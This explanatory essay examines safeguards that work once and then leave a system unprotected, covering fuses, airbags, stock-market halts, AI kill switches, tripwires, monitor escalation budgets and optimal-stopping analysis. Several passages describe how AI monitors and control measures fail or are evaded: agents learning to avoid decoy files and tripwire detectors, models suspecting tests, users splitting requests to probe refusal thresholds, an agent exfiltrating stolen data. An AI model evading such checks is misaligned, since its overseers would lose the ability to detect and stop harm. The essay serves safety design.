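# Single-use safeguards that trigger early and leave the system unprotected later

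## What is a single-use safeguard?

A single-use safeguard is a mechanism that acts once to prevent or limit harm, then does nothing until someone replaces or resets it. Electrical fuses and car airbags are examples, and some mechanisms for stopping AI systems work the same way. If a small problem triggers one, a larger problem may arrive before anyone has replaced or reset it.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on its own, to tidy its file archive. A separate program scores each command for danger from 1 to 10 before it runs, and a score of 7 or more triggers an emergency stop that cuts the agent's access to the servers. One day the agent tries forty times in a minute to delete a damaged temporary file. The score reaches 7 and triggers the stop, although the attempts would not have harmed the company. The operator sees a file error in the log and restarts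 the agent, but forgets to reset the emergency stop, which has a separate switch. A week later the agent misreads an instruction and sends a command to delete the customer database. The program scores the command 10 and logs the score, but the command still runs because the emergency stop is off.

The score of 7 is the trigger threshold, the signal level at which a safeguard acts. The damaged file was a false alarm, which is a trigger when no harmful event is under way. If the agent had instead overwritten an afternoon's work on a draft, the loss would have been a minor event, a real but small harm. Losing the database is a severe event, a harm large enough that preventing it was the company's chief reason for installing the stop. Between the two Mondays the stop was spent, meaning it had acted and could not act again yet.

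Nobody designed this stop for a single use. A resettable safeguard can easily be made ready again after it acts, and this one needed only the flip of a switch. Whether a safeguard is single-use therefore depends on what people do after it fires as well as on how engineers built it. Machine designers have long known this. The engineers' forum PLCtalk reproduces a clause from a machine-safety standard that allows a manual reset to succeed only if all safety functions and safeguards are working, and the reset itself may not set anything moving. Similarly, under the international standard for emergency stops, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the stop holds until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. An agent built to the PLCtalk clause would not have started on that first Monday. It would have failed closed, which means that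 the activity stops when the safeguard is spent instead of running unprotected.

A few more terms apply to safeguards with several uses. An intervention budget is the fixed number of times, or amount of effort, that people can use a safeguard in a given period. A reserve is the part of that budget that people may not use on minor events. The value of keeping is the harm that a safeguard can be expected to prevent later if it does not act now. On the first Monday, this was the loss of the database, discounted by the chance that nothing would ever threaten it. A graded response is a series of increasingly strong responses, each with its own trigger threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends one for AI agents, from throttling and pausing to isolation and then full termination, with thresholds in proportion to the severity of what the operators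 detect.

### Five ways to use up a safeguard

The plainest single-use safeguards are physical. A fuse protects a circuit because a strip of metal inside it melts, so EPRI's *Fuse* calls it a "sacrificial device". Railway detonators were small explosive charges that a guard clipped to the rail behind a stranded train, so that the wheels of the next train would set them off and warn its driver. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt machines and AI systems, describes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898. The guard had to lay five charges over at least three-quarters of a mile. Once a driver had heard one explode, the absence of any further signal counted as a danger signal, so the line failed closed after a detonator was spent.

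A rule can also limit the use of a safeguard that could physically work indefinitely. Perez recounts that under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may halt a dangerous activity by its own order when a lawsuit is impracticable. The order lasts at most sixty days, even if the pollution is still just as bad when it expires. Legislators accept that gap because the power to halt activities can be abused. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems should also expire, and be renewed only on fresh evidence of need.

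When the safeguard is a person, their attention can run out. A heavy load of alerts tires people, and Perez notes that vigilance also decays in people who watch a process that rarely needs them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers skill as well. Many schemes for controlling AI systems give trusted people a limited budget of outputs to audit, and assume that an audit always exposes an attack. If accuracy instead depends on how well the auditors have kept up their skill, safety can fall even though the monitor and the budget stay the same. This result is theoretical, but it points to a real difference from the fuse, since a reviewer whom nobody calls on may be less effective a year later, while an unused fuse works as well as before.

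Some safeguards work only while their target doesn't know about them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, so the tests revealed very little about how the cars behaved on the road. Perez points out that AI models in safety experiments also often suspect they are being tested. A hidden test can stop working once it succeeds. For example, a decoy file of passwords that no honest task requires exposes the first agent to open it. If later agents learn what happened, they can avoid the decoy and look for real passwords elsewhere, so the file no longer catches anything even though it is intact and active.

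Finally, people can become unwilling to use a safeguard again. The oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers. According to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010), the rig's chief electronics technician testified that its fire and gas alarm had been set to "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* disputes part of this, arguing that an inhibited alarm on such a system still sounded for the watch on the bridge and lost only its automatic effects, which a rig with that many people on duty arguably did not need. On either account, nothing had broken, but someone had turned off the automatic response, so a general alarm depended on whoever was on watch.

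### What remains after an AI safeguard acts

Tripwires, shutdown triggers, rate limits, escalation budgets and refusal thresholds leave a system in quite different states after they trigger, so it is a mistake to treat them all as single-use.

Alignment Forum's *Tripwire* defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI (roughly, that it is pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and shuts it down automatically. The idea dates back at least to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which, according to EA Forum, lists tripwires among the methods that restrict what an AI can do rather than what it wants. The shutdown lasts until someone lifts it, but the detector may stop being useful as soon as the next system can learn what triggered it. *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, remarks that tripwires "seem to just stall a superintelligence".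 That is fair, but stalling gives the developers time, and the triggered tripwire gives them new evidence.

In AI policy, "tripwire" has another meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a capability that would call for strong and possibly costly protections if a model acquired it. Crossing such a tripwire obliges the developer to add those protections but does not halt anything by itself, so its value depends on the developer's willingness to meet the obligation.

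A shutdown trigger halts a running system when a measured condition crosses a threshold. Chemical plants have had them for decades, and *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) traces the AI "kill switch" back to emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. A shutdown protects for as long as the system stays off. The agent in the invented case was harmless while it was off, even though its only stop had been used, and became unprotected when the operator restarted it. The conditions for restarting therefore matter as much as the trigger. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the model and lifted the ban only once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

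Halting a system usually makes it safe, but not always. An agent's messages, payments and scheduled tasks continue after the agent stops. A halt can also disable another safeguard. In July 2013, a crew left an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. A small fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. This was the right way to deal with the fire, but it also cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

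Rate limits cap how much a system or a user may do in a period, such as a hundred file deletions an hour. The cap blocks every deletion after the hundredth, and the allowance renews automatically the next hour, so a rate limit, unlike a fuse, is not single-use. But it can still let through a single deletion that does severe damage, and a burst of harmless activity can use up the hour's allowance and leave the agent unable to make an urgent repair.

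An escalation budget is an intervention budget that limits how many cases an automated monitor may pass to people for a decision. This budget does get used up. If a team can read fifty cases a day and fifty trivial ones arrive by noon, a serious case at three o'clock waits until the next day or goes through unread. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express the budget as a share of traffic, allowing a monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. They also found that when an agent refused a harmful request at the outset, so that no harm could follow, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of those runs on most of the models tested. Escalating these runs would use up reviewers' time on dangers that another safeguard had already dealt with.

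That other safeguard is the refusal threshold, the level of apparent harm at which a model declines a request. A model can refuse again immediately, and refusing doesn't make it less able to refuse later. Users can learn something from each refusal about where the threshold lies, which helps anyone who wants to rephrase the request or split it into innocent-looking pieces. Some operators build a graded response on this repeatable safeguard, so that repeated refusals lead to a stronger measure. Under a Chinese technical document that Perez cites, providers suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

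### Three errors

Perez starts with the example of an escalator's stop button, which people may press needlessly or fail to press when they should. For a single-use safeguard, it helps to divide needless activation into two errors, firing on a false alarm and firing on a minor event. The third error is failing to fire during a severe event.

A single-use safeguard that fires on a false alarm is used up without preventing any harm. Firing on a minor event prevents some harm, and may not be an error if the safeguard can be reset. If it can't be reset, firing is an error when the harm prevented is smaller than the value of keeping the safeguard, but whoever decides can't see the later event that would determine that value. People more readily notice the opposite error, failing to use a safeguard when it is needed. In February 2026, for example, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator in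 a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past the stop button, and he died ten days later.

In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early to be useful, and one at message 71 is too late. Their scoring counts only a monitor's first flag, so each monitor effectively has a single use. On attacks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the harmful runs within the 10% budget, but the first flag fell in the right stretch in only 14–50%. Almost all of the gap came from flagging too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These figures probably make the monitors look somewhat worse than they are. Allowing four messages' grace raised the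 scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points, and when two AI raters marked where the harm began in forty transcripts, they picked the same message only about two-thirds of the time. An early flag that blocks the whole run also stops the attack, though it interrupts work that had not yet gone wrong. The protection is lost when the flag goes to a reviewer who sees a harmless step and lets the agent continue.

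Moving the trigger threshold trades these errors against each other. The safeguard fires when the measured signal X is at or above the threshold θ. Lowering θ can only reduce the chance of not firing in a severe event, P(X < θ | severe event), but it can only increase the chances of firing on a false alarm, P(X ≥ θ | no event), and on a minor event, P(X ≥ θ | minor event). Reducing all three probabilities together requires a better signal.

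Making a single-use safeguard more sensitive can also leave the system less protected later. Suppose the company's stop catches 80% of severe events and fires on lesser events in 1% of weeks, and lowering its threshold raises those figures to 99% and 5%. If the operator re-arms the stop every time it fires, the lower threshold protects the company better. If nobody re-arms it, the chance that it is still ready after 52 weeks without a severe event falls from 0.99<sup>52</sup>, or about 59%, to 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 7%. The chance of stopping a severe event in week 53 then falls from 47% to 7%.

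## What do airbags and stock-market halts show?

A front airbag and a stock-market halt can both be used up partway through the emergency that triggered them. A workshop has to replace the airbag, while the halt is available again the next morning. Investigators have looked closely at what happened after each was triggered, so the two cases give some idea of how much harm an early trigger does.

### When the car hits something else

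When a car's sensors detect that it is slowing sharply enough in a frontal impact, an igniter sets off a chemical charge that fills the airbag with hot gas within a few hundredths of a second. The gas escapes through vents as the driver's head and chest sink into the bag, so the bag cushions them instead of throwing them back. Within about a second, the bag is limp and the charge has burnt. If the car then slides into a tree, the driver has a seat belt but no front airbag. Front airbags do work in the first impact. US regulators credit them with saving 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, according to *Prompt Management of Airbag Burn Injuries Leads to Optimized Patient Outcomes*.

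The best figures on later impacts come from the National Automotive Sampling System, a US government programme that investigated a sample of crashes, most of which left a car needing a tow. Investigators examined the crash sites and vehicles, and used medical records, police reports and interviews. Their data for 1997 to 2015 cover drivers aged 15 or over who stayed inside the car, in vehicles of model year 1997 or later. When weighted to the whole country, the sample represents about 45 million vehicles. A severe injury here means death or an injury of grade 4 or higher on a six-grade scale.

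For a belted driver, the risk of severe injury was 0.256% in a crash with one impact, 0.564% with two, 0.880% with three and 2.121% with four or more. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.646 percentage points, but the overall rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. About three in ten belted drivers were in a crash with more than one impact, yet those crashes produced 57.9% of the severe injuries. Engineers generally develop restraints using single-impact tests.

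Researchers who reviewed individual cases from 1998 to 2002 found several reasons why a second impact hurt belted drivers more. The first impact had sometimes fired the safety devices, so they were unavailable for the second. It had also crushed the crumple zone, the part of the car that absorbs energy by deforming, which is another single-use safeguard. Some drivers were out of position for the second impact, and some already had an injury that it made worse. In other crashes, more than one impact was severe enough to injure the driver on its own.

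Crashes with more impacts are also more violent, so the eightfold rise between one impact and four can't simply be attributed to spent airbags. Investigators rated 3.1% of single-impact vehicles as having been in a severe crash, compared with 6.5% of those with two impacts, 8.2% with three and 16.5% with four or more. The change in a car's speed during the crash would measure violence better, but investigators lacked it for about half the vehicles. The injury figures also don't separate drivers whose airbag fired in the first impact from those whose airbag was still ready for the second.

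The violence of the crashes does not fully explain the higher injury risk in multi-impact crashes, though. In the 1998–2002 data, the average change in speed was similar in single-impact and multi-impact crashes. Among crashes with moderate or high changes in speed, the risk of a high-severity injury was about 1.5 times as great when there was more than one impact. That factor is probably closer to the true effect of the extra impacts, and spent airbags account for only part of it.

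A rear impact doesn't normally fire the front airbag. Belted drivers whose car had a rear impact and then a frontal one had a 0.100% risk of severe injury, almost the same as the 0.099% for a rear impact alone. With two frontal impacts the risk was 0.401%, compared with 0.214% for one. We would expect this pattern if the first frontal impact often used up the protection at the front of the car. But many of the rear-then-front crashes were presumably low-speed collisions in queues of traffic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

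Unlike an airbag, a seat belt keeps restraining the driver after the first impact. Belted drivers had a 73% lower risk of severe injury than unbelted drivers in crashes with one impact, 82% lower with two and 83% lower with three. The benefit fell only in crashes with four or more impacts, to 66%.

### Airbags that do not fire at all

An airbag can also fail to deploy when the driver needs it. Raj and Digges (2010), in *Characteristics of Frontal Crashes with Serious Injuries and Airbag Non-deployment*, found that reported deaths in frontal crashes without airbag deployment had risen from 500 to 780 a year in five years. About 90% of these fatal crashes involved several impacts, most often with a kerb or guardrail and then a tree or pole. In a separate sample of serious-injury crashes investigated in depth, only about 27% may have been related to multiple impacts. The two samples cover different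 kinds of crash, and neither figure measures how often the first impact kept the airbag from firing. However, most of the multi-impact crashes in the second sample included a later impact that changed the car's speed by more than 20 miles per hour, enough for an airbag to have helped.

The airbag correctly did not fire when the car hit the kerb, a minor event, but it also failed to fire at the tree, the severe one, so saving it gave no protection. Keeping a safeguard in reserve helps only if its trigger still works after the minor event.

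Raj and Digges proposed a crash test with a breakaway pole in front of the barrier, to push carmakers to improve the trigger. Hyundai has worked on the same problem. *Hyundai to Offer Air-Bag System for Multiple Collisions* (Clinton, 2019) describes a system that checks where the occupants are after a first collision too weak to fire the airbags, then adjusts the collision intensity needed for deployment so that the airbags respond sooner in the second impact. Hyundai gave no launch date. The system is for airbags that have not yet fired, and Clinton describes no way to reinflate a spent one.

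Protecting someone after the front airbag has fired requires different hardware. Crash researchers have suggested front airbags that hold their pressure for five seconds or more, or that have a backup chamber. Curtain airbags, which hang along the side windows, already protect for longer. Engineers still have to decide which devices should fire at the first impact and which should wait, and that depends on where a single-use safeguard's trigger threshold should be set.

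### Thirty years of moving the threshold

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 22.6%. The following year US exchanges introduced "circuit breakers", rules that temporarily stop all share trading after a steep fall. Regulators wanted to give buyers and sellers time to absorb the news, and to avoid a disorderly breakdown in which individual markets shut without coordination. They did not intend the rules to hold prices up. The severe event is therefore a market that stops working, with or without a large fall in prices.

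The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since:

| Rules from | First halt | Second halt | Third halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | none | No halts; by July 1996 the same points equalled falls of 4.5% and 7% |
| 1997 | 350 points (about 5.4%) | 550 points (about 8.5%) | none | Both halts on 27 October 1997, at falls of 4.54% and about 7.2% |
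| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | No halt in the crash of 6 May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | The first halt on four days in March 2020 |

The early rules set the thresholds for halting trading in index points, so rising share prices made halts easier to trigger without anyone deciding to change the rules. Regulators had noticed this by 1996, and the increase to 350 and 550 points was meant to correct it. But by the autumn of 1997 the market had risen again, which made the new thresholds more sensitive too.

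The first halt under the scheme came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen 4.54%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, reviewed the day in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). They found that the Dow had fallen that far on eleven earlier days since 1945. Every firm they interviewed thought the threshold was too low. Trading had been orderly, few firms needed the half-hour to check their systems, and most traders just waited for the halt to end. The staff concluded that the halt had been "benign but of little utility".

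After the first halt, trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. The Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the second threshold and closing the market half an hour early. None of the traders interviewed saw much purpose in the early close. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not properly close out an options position, and the staff warned that such losses could have been far worse on a day when many options expired. The next day the Dow rose 4.71%. The staff concluded that halts should be reserved for declines large enough to threaten a breakdown in trading, and that the market should reach a normal close whenever possible.

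The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in April 1998. Under these higher thresholds, the market-wide halt did not trigger on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 and then rebounded within minutes. About one security in seven fell by 10% or more from its 2:40 price, and some traded for a single cent. According to IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better.

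A lower threshold alone would not have triggered a first-level halt, because the 1998 rules did not allow one after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. Regulators had added that cut-off to prevent another needless early close. A much smaller safeguard did operate at about 2:45, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, at roughly the time prices stopped falling and began to rise.

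The 2012 rules addressed both faults. They replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, and lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. The first two levels each stop trading for fifteen minutes, but they apply only until 3:25 p.m. and each can be triggered only once a day. The third closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

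### 16 March 2020

Those rules first halted trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. March 16 came closest to the problem of a safeguard that acts early and leaves a gap in protection later.

Investors sold index futures through Sunday night, and prices fell by the overnight limit of 5%. When the stock market opened at 9:30 on Monday morning, the index took one second to cross the 7% threshold that halts trading, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. Trading began to resume at 9:45:01, at lower prices, and the 7% halt could not trigger again until Tuesday.

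The index recovered somewhat during the day, then slid again in the final 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. At its lowest point it was down 12.18%, and it closed down 12%. Its loss never reached 13%, so there was no second halt, even though the index had fallen more than five percentage points beyond the threshold for the first.

Those figures understate the gap, because the fifteen-minute halts stop applying at 3:25 p.m., when the last 35 minutes of trading begin. If the index had fallen past 13% during the late slide, trading would have continued unless the fall reached 20%.

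The gap did not necessarily do any harm. The halts are meant to keep trading orderly, and a market can fall 12% in an orderly way when the news is bad enough. Traders also had protection from a separate rule, limit up-limit down, which pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves outside a set band. This rule continued to apply after the market-wide halt. It triggered more pauses on 16 March than on the other three days, especially in the first half-hour after reopening, and more of them came from prices rising too fast than falling too fast.

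Making the 7% halt reusable would also have had a drawback. According to the New York Stock Exchange, as quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, prices stayed near the 7% mark for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days, and until noon on the 16th. If every new crossing had triggered another fifteen-minute halt, the market might have been shut for much of those days.

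The exchanges judged that the system had worked and gave their reasons in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms. On each of the four days, trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within fifteen minutes of the halt's end. Price quotes, which had been jumping around before the halts, soon settled. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records that the New York Stock Exchange adopted these conclusions when it applied to make the 2012 rules permanent.

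The exchanges were assessing their own rules, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a similar overall view by comparing how trading changed across stocks around the same halts. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, though, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, so on balance the halts seem to have steadied the market. This is decent evidence that the first halt was useful, but it doesn't show whether a second one, at a market fall somewhere between 7% and 13%, would have been useful too.

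Three of the four halts had come within six minutes of the open, so an industry task force considered three ways of saving the first halt for later in the day: starting the rule at 9:45, setting a higher threshold for the first fifteen minutes, or treating the overnight fall in futures as the first warning and halting only at 13%. It rejected all three because the opening minutes are often the most volatile, the next crisis might break at 9:29, and traders knew the existing rule and valued its simplicity. These are good reasons for protecting the open, but none addresses how useful the halt might have been if kept for the afternoon.

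A daily reset limits how long such a gap can last. South Korea has a similar scheme, with thresholds at 8%, 15% and 20%, and each halt can be used only once a day. On Tuesday 28 July 2026, the country's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% and triggered the first-level halt, as Xinhua reported in *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index fell more than 8% again on Wednesday and triggered the eighth halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Another halt followed on 6 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

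### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

Some critics think the prospect of a trading halt can help to cause one. If investors know that trading will stop at a certain level, those who want to sell may hurry to do so before the market reaches it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reported the objection during the March 2020 halts. The effect would be a serious defect in a single-use safeguard, because the threshold would make some minor events large enough to use it up.

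The theory goes back to a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which Jian, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The model has two trading periods and some investors who need to trade for reasons such as raising cash. Without a halt, they spread their trades over both periods. When the price approaches a halt threshold, they bring their trades forward for fear of being shut out. This makes prices swing more and the halt more likely.

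China seemed to provide an example. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. and, after the halt, reached 7% at 1:33. On 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, so investors could trade for less than fifteen minutes that day. Regulators suspended the scheme from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market lost more than a tenth of its value.

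Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures to see whether the thresholds had contributed. As the index neared a threshold, the next price move was no more likely to be downward and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Demand for immediate trades rose with no increase in the supply of offers to meet it. In a period without the rule, when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered a halt, distance from the would-be threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison is the best evidence for a magnet effect in China, though the rule lasted only four days and halts occurred on just two of them.

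The American evidence from 1997 is mixed on whether halt thresholds pull prices toward them. At 1:59 p.m. on 27 October the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold, then recovered about 70 points, which is evidence against a strong pull. The evidence for a pull is stronger at the second threshold. Share prices fell at about 0.10% a minute in the 24 minutes before the early close, against 0.03% a minute before the first halt and 0.01% in the morning. Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed believed that the second threshold had drawn the market down. Yet the fall did not steadily accelerate as the threshold approached, and the staff could not separate the threshold's effect from that of fear among traders.

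The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in 2020. One of its arguments, that prices were not tied to the 7% level because the index kept falling after each halt, is weak. The theory predicts a rush of selling before the threshold and doesn't require prices to stop there. The events of 11 March are better evidence, since the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center, however, thought that price falls had appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, though it acknowledged that it was difficult to know what would have happened without one. The halt on 16 March adds little evidence either way, since there was only one second of trading before it.

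Researchers have many more cases of short pauses to study. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) analysed 3,271 short pauses on two large European trading venues. Trading became slower and less aggressive as the trigger approached, the reverse of a magnet effect.

Much of the disagreement may come from treating all thresholds alike. In China in 2016 and in the United States in 1997, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it ended trading for the day, so sellers had good reason to hurry. Under the 2012 US rules, the second threshold is six points beyond the first and halts trading for only another fifteen minutes. The magnet effect is therefore most plausible where a first halt leaves the market close to a much longer one. The 20% threshold in the current US rules could still have this effect, since it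 closes the market for the day, but the Working Group had no data on it and drew no conclusion.

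## When should a safeguard with one use be spent?

The task force that considered saving the first trading halt for later in the day had to weigh an immediate fall in the market against later falls that might never come. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Events arrive one at a time, and at each one somebody must use their only chance or wait, without knowing what comes next. According to *Knowing When To Stop* (2009), Arthur Cayley solved an early example, about buying lottery tickets, in 1875. In the textbook version, a seller must accept one of a series of offers before a deadline. The same mathematics applies to a safeguard if the harm it prevents replaces the price. However, an event still does its damage when the safeguard is held back, while a seller loses nothing by turning down a poor offer.

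### Working back from the last event

Suppose an operator can use a safeguard only once and expects several events before replacing it. At the last event, the operator has no reason to save the safeguard, because it will prevent nothing afterwards. At the second-to-last event, the operator can use it or save it for the last one, and should choose whichever prevents more harm on average. The average harm prevented by that choice is what the operator gives up by using the safeguard at the third-to-last event. Repeating this comparison for each earlier event shows when to use the safeguard, all the way back to the first event.

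Let v(k) be the value of keeping the safeguard when k events are still to come, p the probability that the present event is real, and h the harm that the safeguard would prevent if it is. The rule is to act when

p × h > v(k).

If an alarm has a 30% chance of being real, and using the safeguard would save $200,000 if it is, the operator should use the safeguard only if keeping it for later is worth less than the expected saving of $60,000.

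The quantity h is the harm the safeguard prevents, which may be less than the total harm the event would do. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) study an AI assistant that may overrule a human chess player once per game. They measure the benefit of overruling as the player's expected result after the assistant's move minus the expected result without it, assuming the human plays on alone in both cases. Choosing when to overrule during the game is then an optimal stopping problem. Measured the same way, a shutdown that someone will reverse ten minutes later may prevent very little. Any harm from firing the safeguard, such as lost work, is subtracted from the left-hand side, and if stopping this event makes later ones less likely, that benefit is added. An operator with several uses left gives up less by using one, so v(k)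 is lower.

The harm from events that occur without the safeguard being used does not need to be counted separately. Total harm is the harm all the events would do without the safeguard, minus the harm it prevents, so the rule that prevents the most harm also leaves the least. This fails if an event is bad enough to end the activity altogether, because a safeguard saved for later would then have no use.

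For a worked case, take five events, all real, each with a severity equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The operator sees the severity before deciding, and the safeguard prevents all of it. With one event to go, the safeguard prevents 0.5 on average, so v(1) = 0.5. With more to go, the next event falls below v(k) with probability v(k), and the operator keeps a safeguard worth v(k). Otherwise the operator stops an event whose average severity is halfway between v(k) and 1. Adding the two possibilities gives

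v(k+1) = v(k)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − v(k)) × (1 + v(k))/2 = (1 + v(k)<sup>2</sup>)/2.

| Event | Events still to come | Act if severity exceeds | Chance the safeguard is still ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.742 | 100% |
| Second | 3 | 0.695 | 74% |
| Third | 2 | 0.625 | 52% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 16% |

This rule prevents 0.775 units of harm on average. A rule that fires at anything above 0.2 prevents 0.600, because it fires at the first event four times out of five. The best fixed threshold, about 0.585, prevents 0.738, so most of the gain over the 0.2 rule comes from setting a higher threshold and the rest from lowering it as the events run out. With hindsight, always using the safeguard on the worst of the five events would prevent 0.833.

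The careful rule only modestly reduces the harm that gets through, from 1.90 to 1.72 units out of the 2.5 that five such events do in total. Spending a safeguard early is therefore not a terrible mistake when events are all of roughly similar size.

### When disasters are rare

The method works for any known spread of severities. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* gives the general form, in which v(k+1) is the average of the larger of the next event's severity and v(k). The answer changes a great deal when a few events are far worse than the rest.

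Suppose a system faces 100 independent events, each with a 1% chance of having severity 1,000 and otherwise a severity of 1. A safeguard that fires at the first event prevents about 11 units of severity on average (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1). One that waits for a disaster prevents about 634, because the chance of at least one disaster in 100 events is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63.4%. Even when only one event remains after a minor one, saving the safeguard for it prevents about 11 units on average, compared with 1 for using it immediately. The operator should therefore use the safeguard on a minor event only if that event is the last.

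Waiting lets up to 99 minor events through, but a single-use safeguard could have stopped only one of them, so waiting adds at most one unit of harm. In 37% of periods no disaster comes and waiting has no benefit. In 26% there are two or more disasters, and the safeguard can stop only one of them.

All this assumes that the operator can recognise a disaster when it arrives. Suppose the present event is ambiguous, but later disasters will be unmistakable. With 99 events still to come, the operator should use the safeguard only if the chance that this event is a disaster exceeds 63%. The threshold falls to 40% with 50 events to come and to about 10% with 10. If later warnings will also be ambiguous, saving the safeguard is worth less, so the operator should use it on weaker evidence.

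### Deadlines and ageing safeguards

In practice, the number of events is rarely fixed. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) models events that arrive at random times before a deadline, which makes the best threshold easier to calculate than with a fixed number. If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an unused safeguard is worth nothing after the deadline, the threshold is n/(n + 2), where n is the number of events expected in the time left. The threshold is 0.83 with ten events expected, 0.5 with two and 0 at the deadline.

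Solving Katriel's equation for three distributions of severity gives the thresholds below, as multiples of the average event's severity. In the exponential case, each extra unit of severity makes events rarer by the same proportion. In the heavy-tailed case, doubling the severity makes events at least that bad a quarter as common.

| Events expected before the deadline | Evenly spread | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
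|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The decision to use the safeguard depends heavily on the distribution of event severities early in a long period, but hardly at all near the end. An operator who is unsure how bad events can get will therefore make the largest errors at the start.

The US trading halts do not follow this pattern. An unused halt has no value after the close, which is a reason to lower the threshold through the afternoon, but the exchanges switch off the first two levels at 3:25 p.m. They want the market to reach a normal close, so in effect they judge that a late halt prevents less harm and has greater drawbacks. That may be right, but it is a claim about h, and the value of keeping the halt in reserve still falls as the close approaches.

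Safeguards can also lose their value without a deadline. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, take the attacker's side. Their subject is when a state should exploit a secret flaw in a rival's computers, given that using it may reveal it and that the rival may fix it anyway. They call the chance that the resource survives being used its Stealth, S, and the chance that it survives a period unused its Persistence, P. If V is the value of having the resource and w discounts next year's gains against this year's, their equation implies that the owner should act when the stakes exceed

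w × (P − S) × V.

The same formula applies to resettable and single-use safeguards. A resettable safeguard is as likely to work next time whether or not it fires, so P equals S, the threshold is zero, and it should fire at every real event. A single-use safeguard cannot work again after firing, so S is zero and the threshold depends on how long the safeguard would last if left unused.

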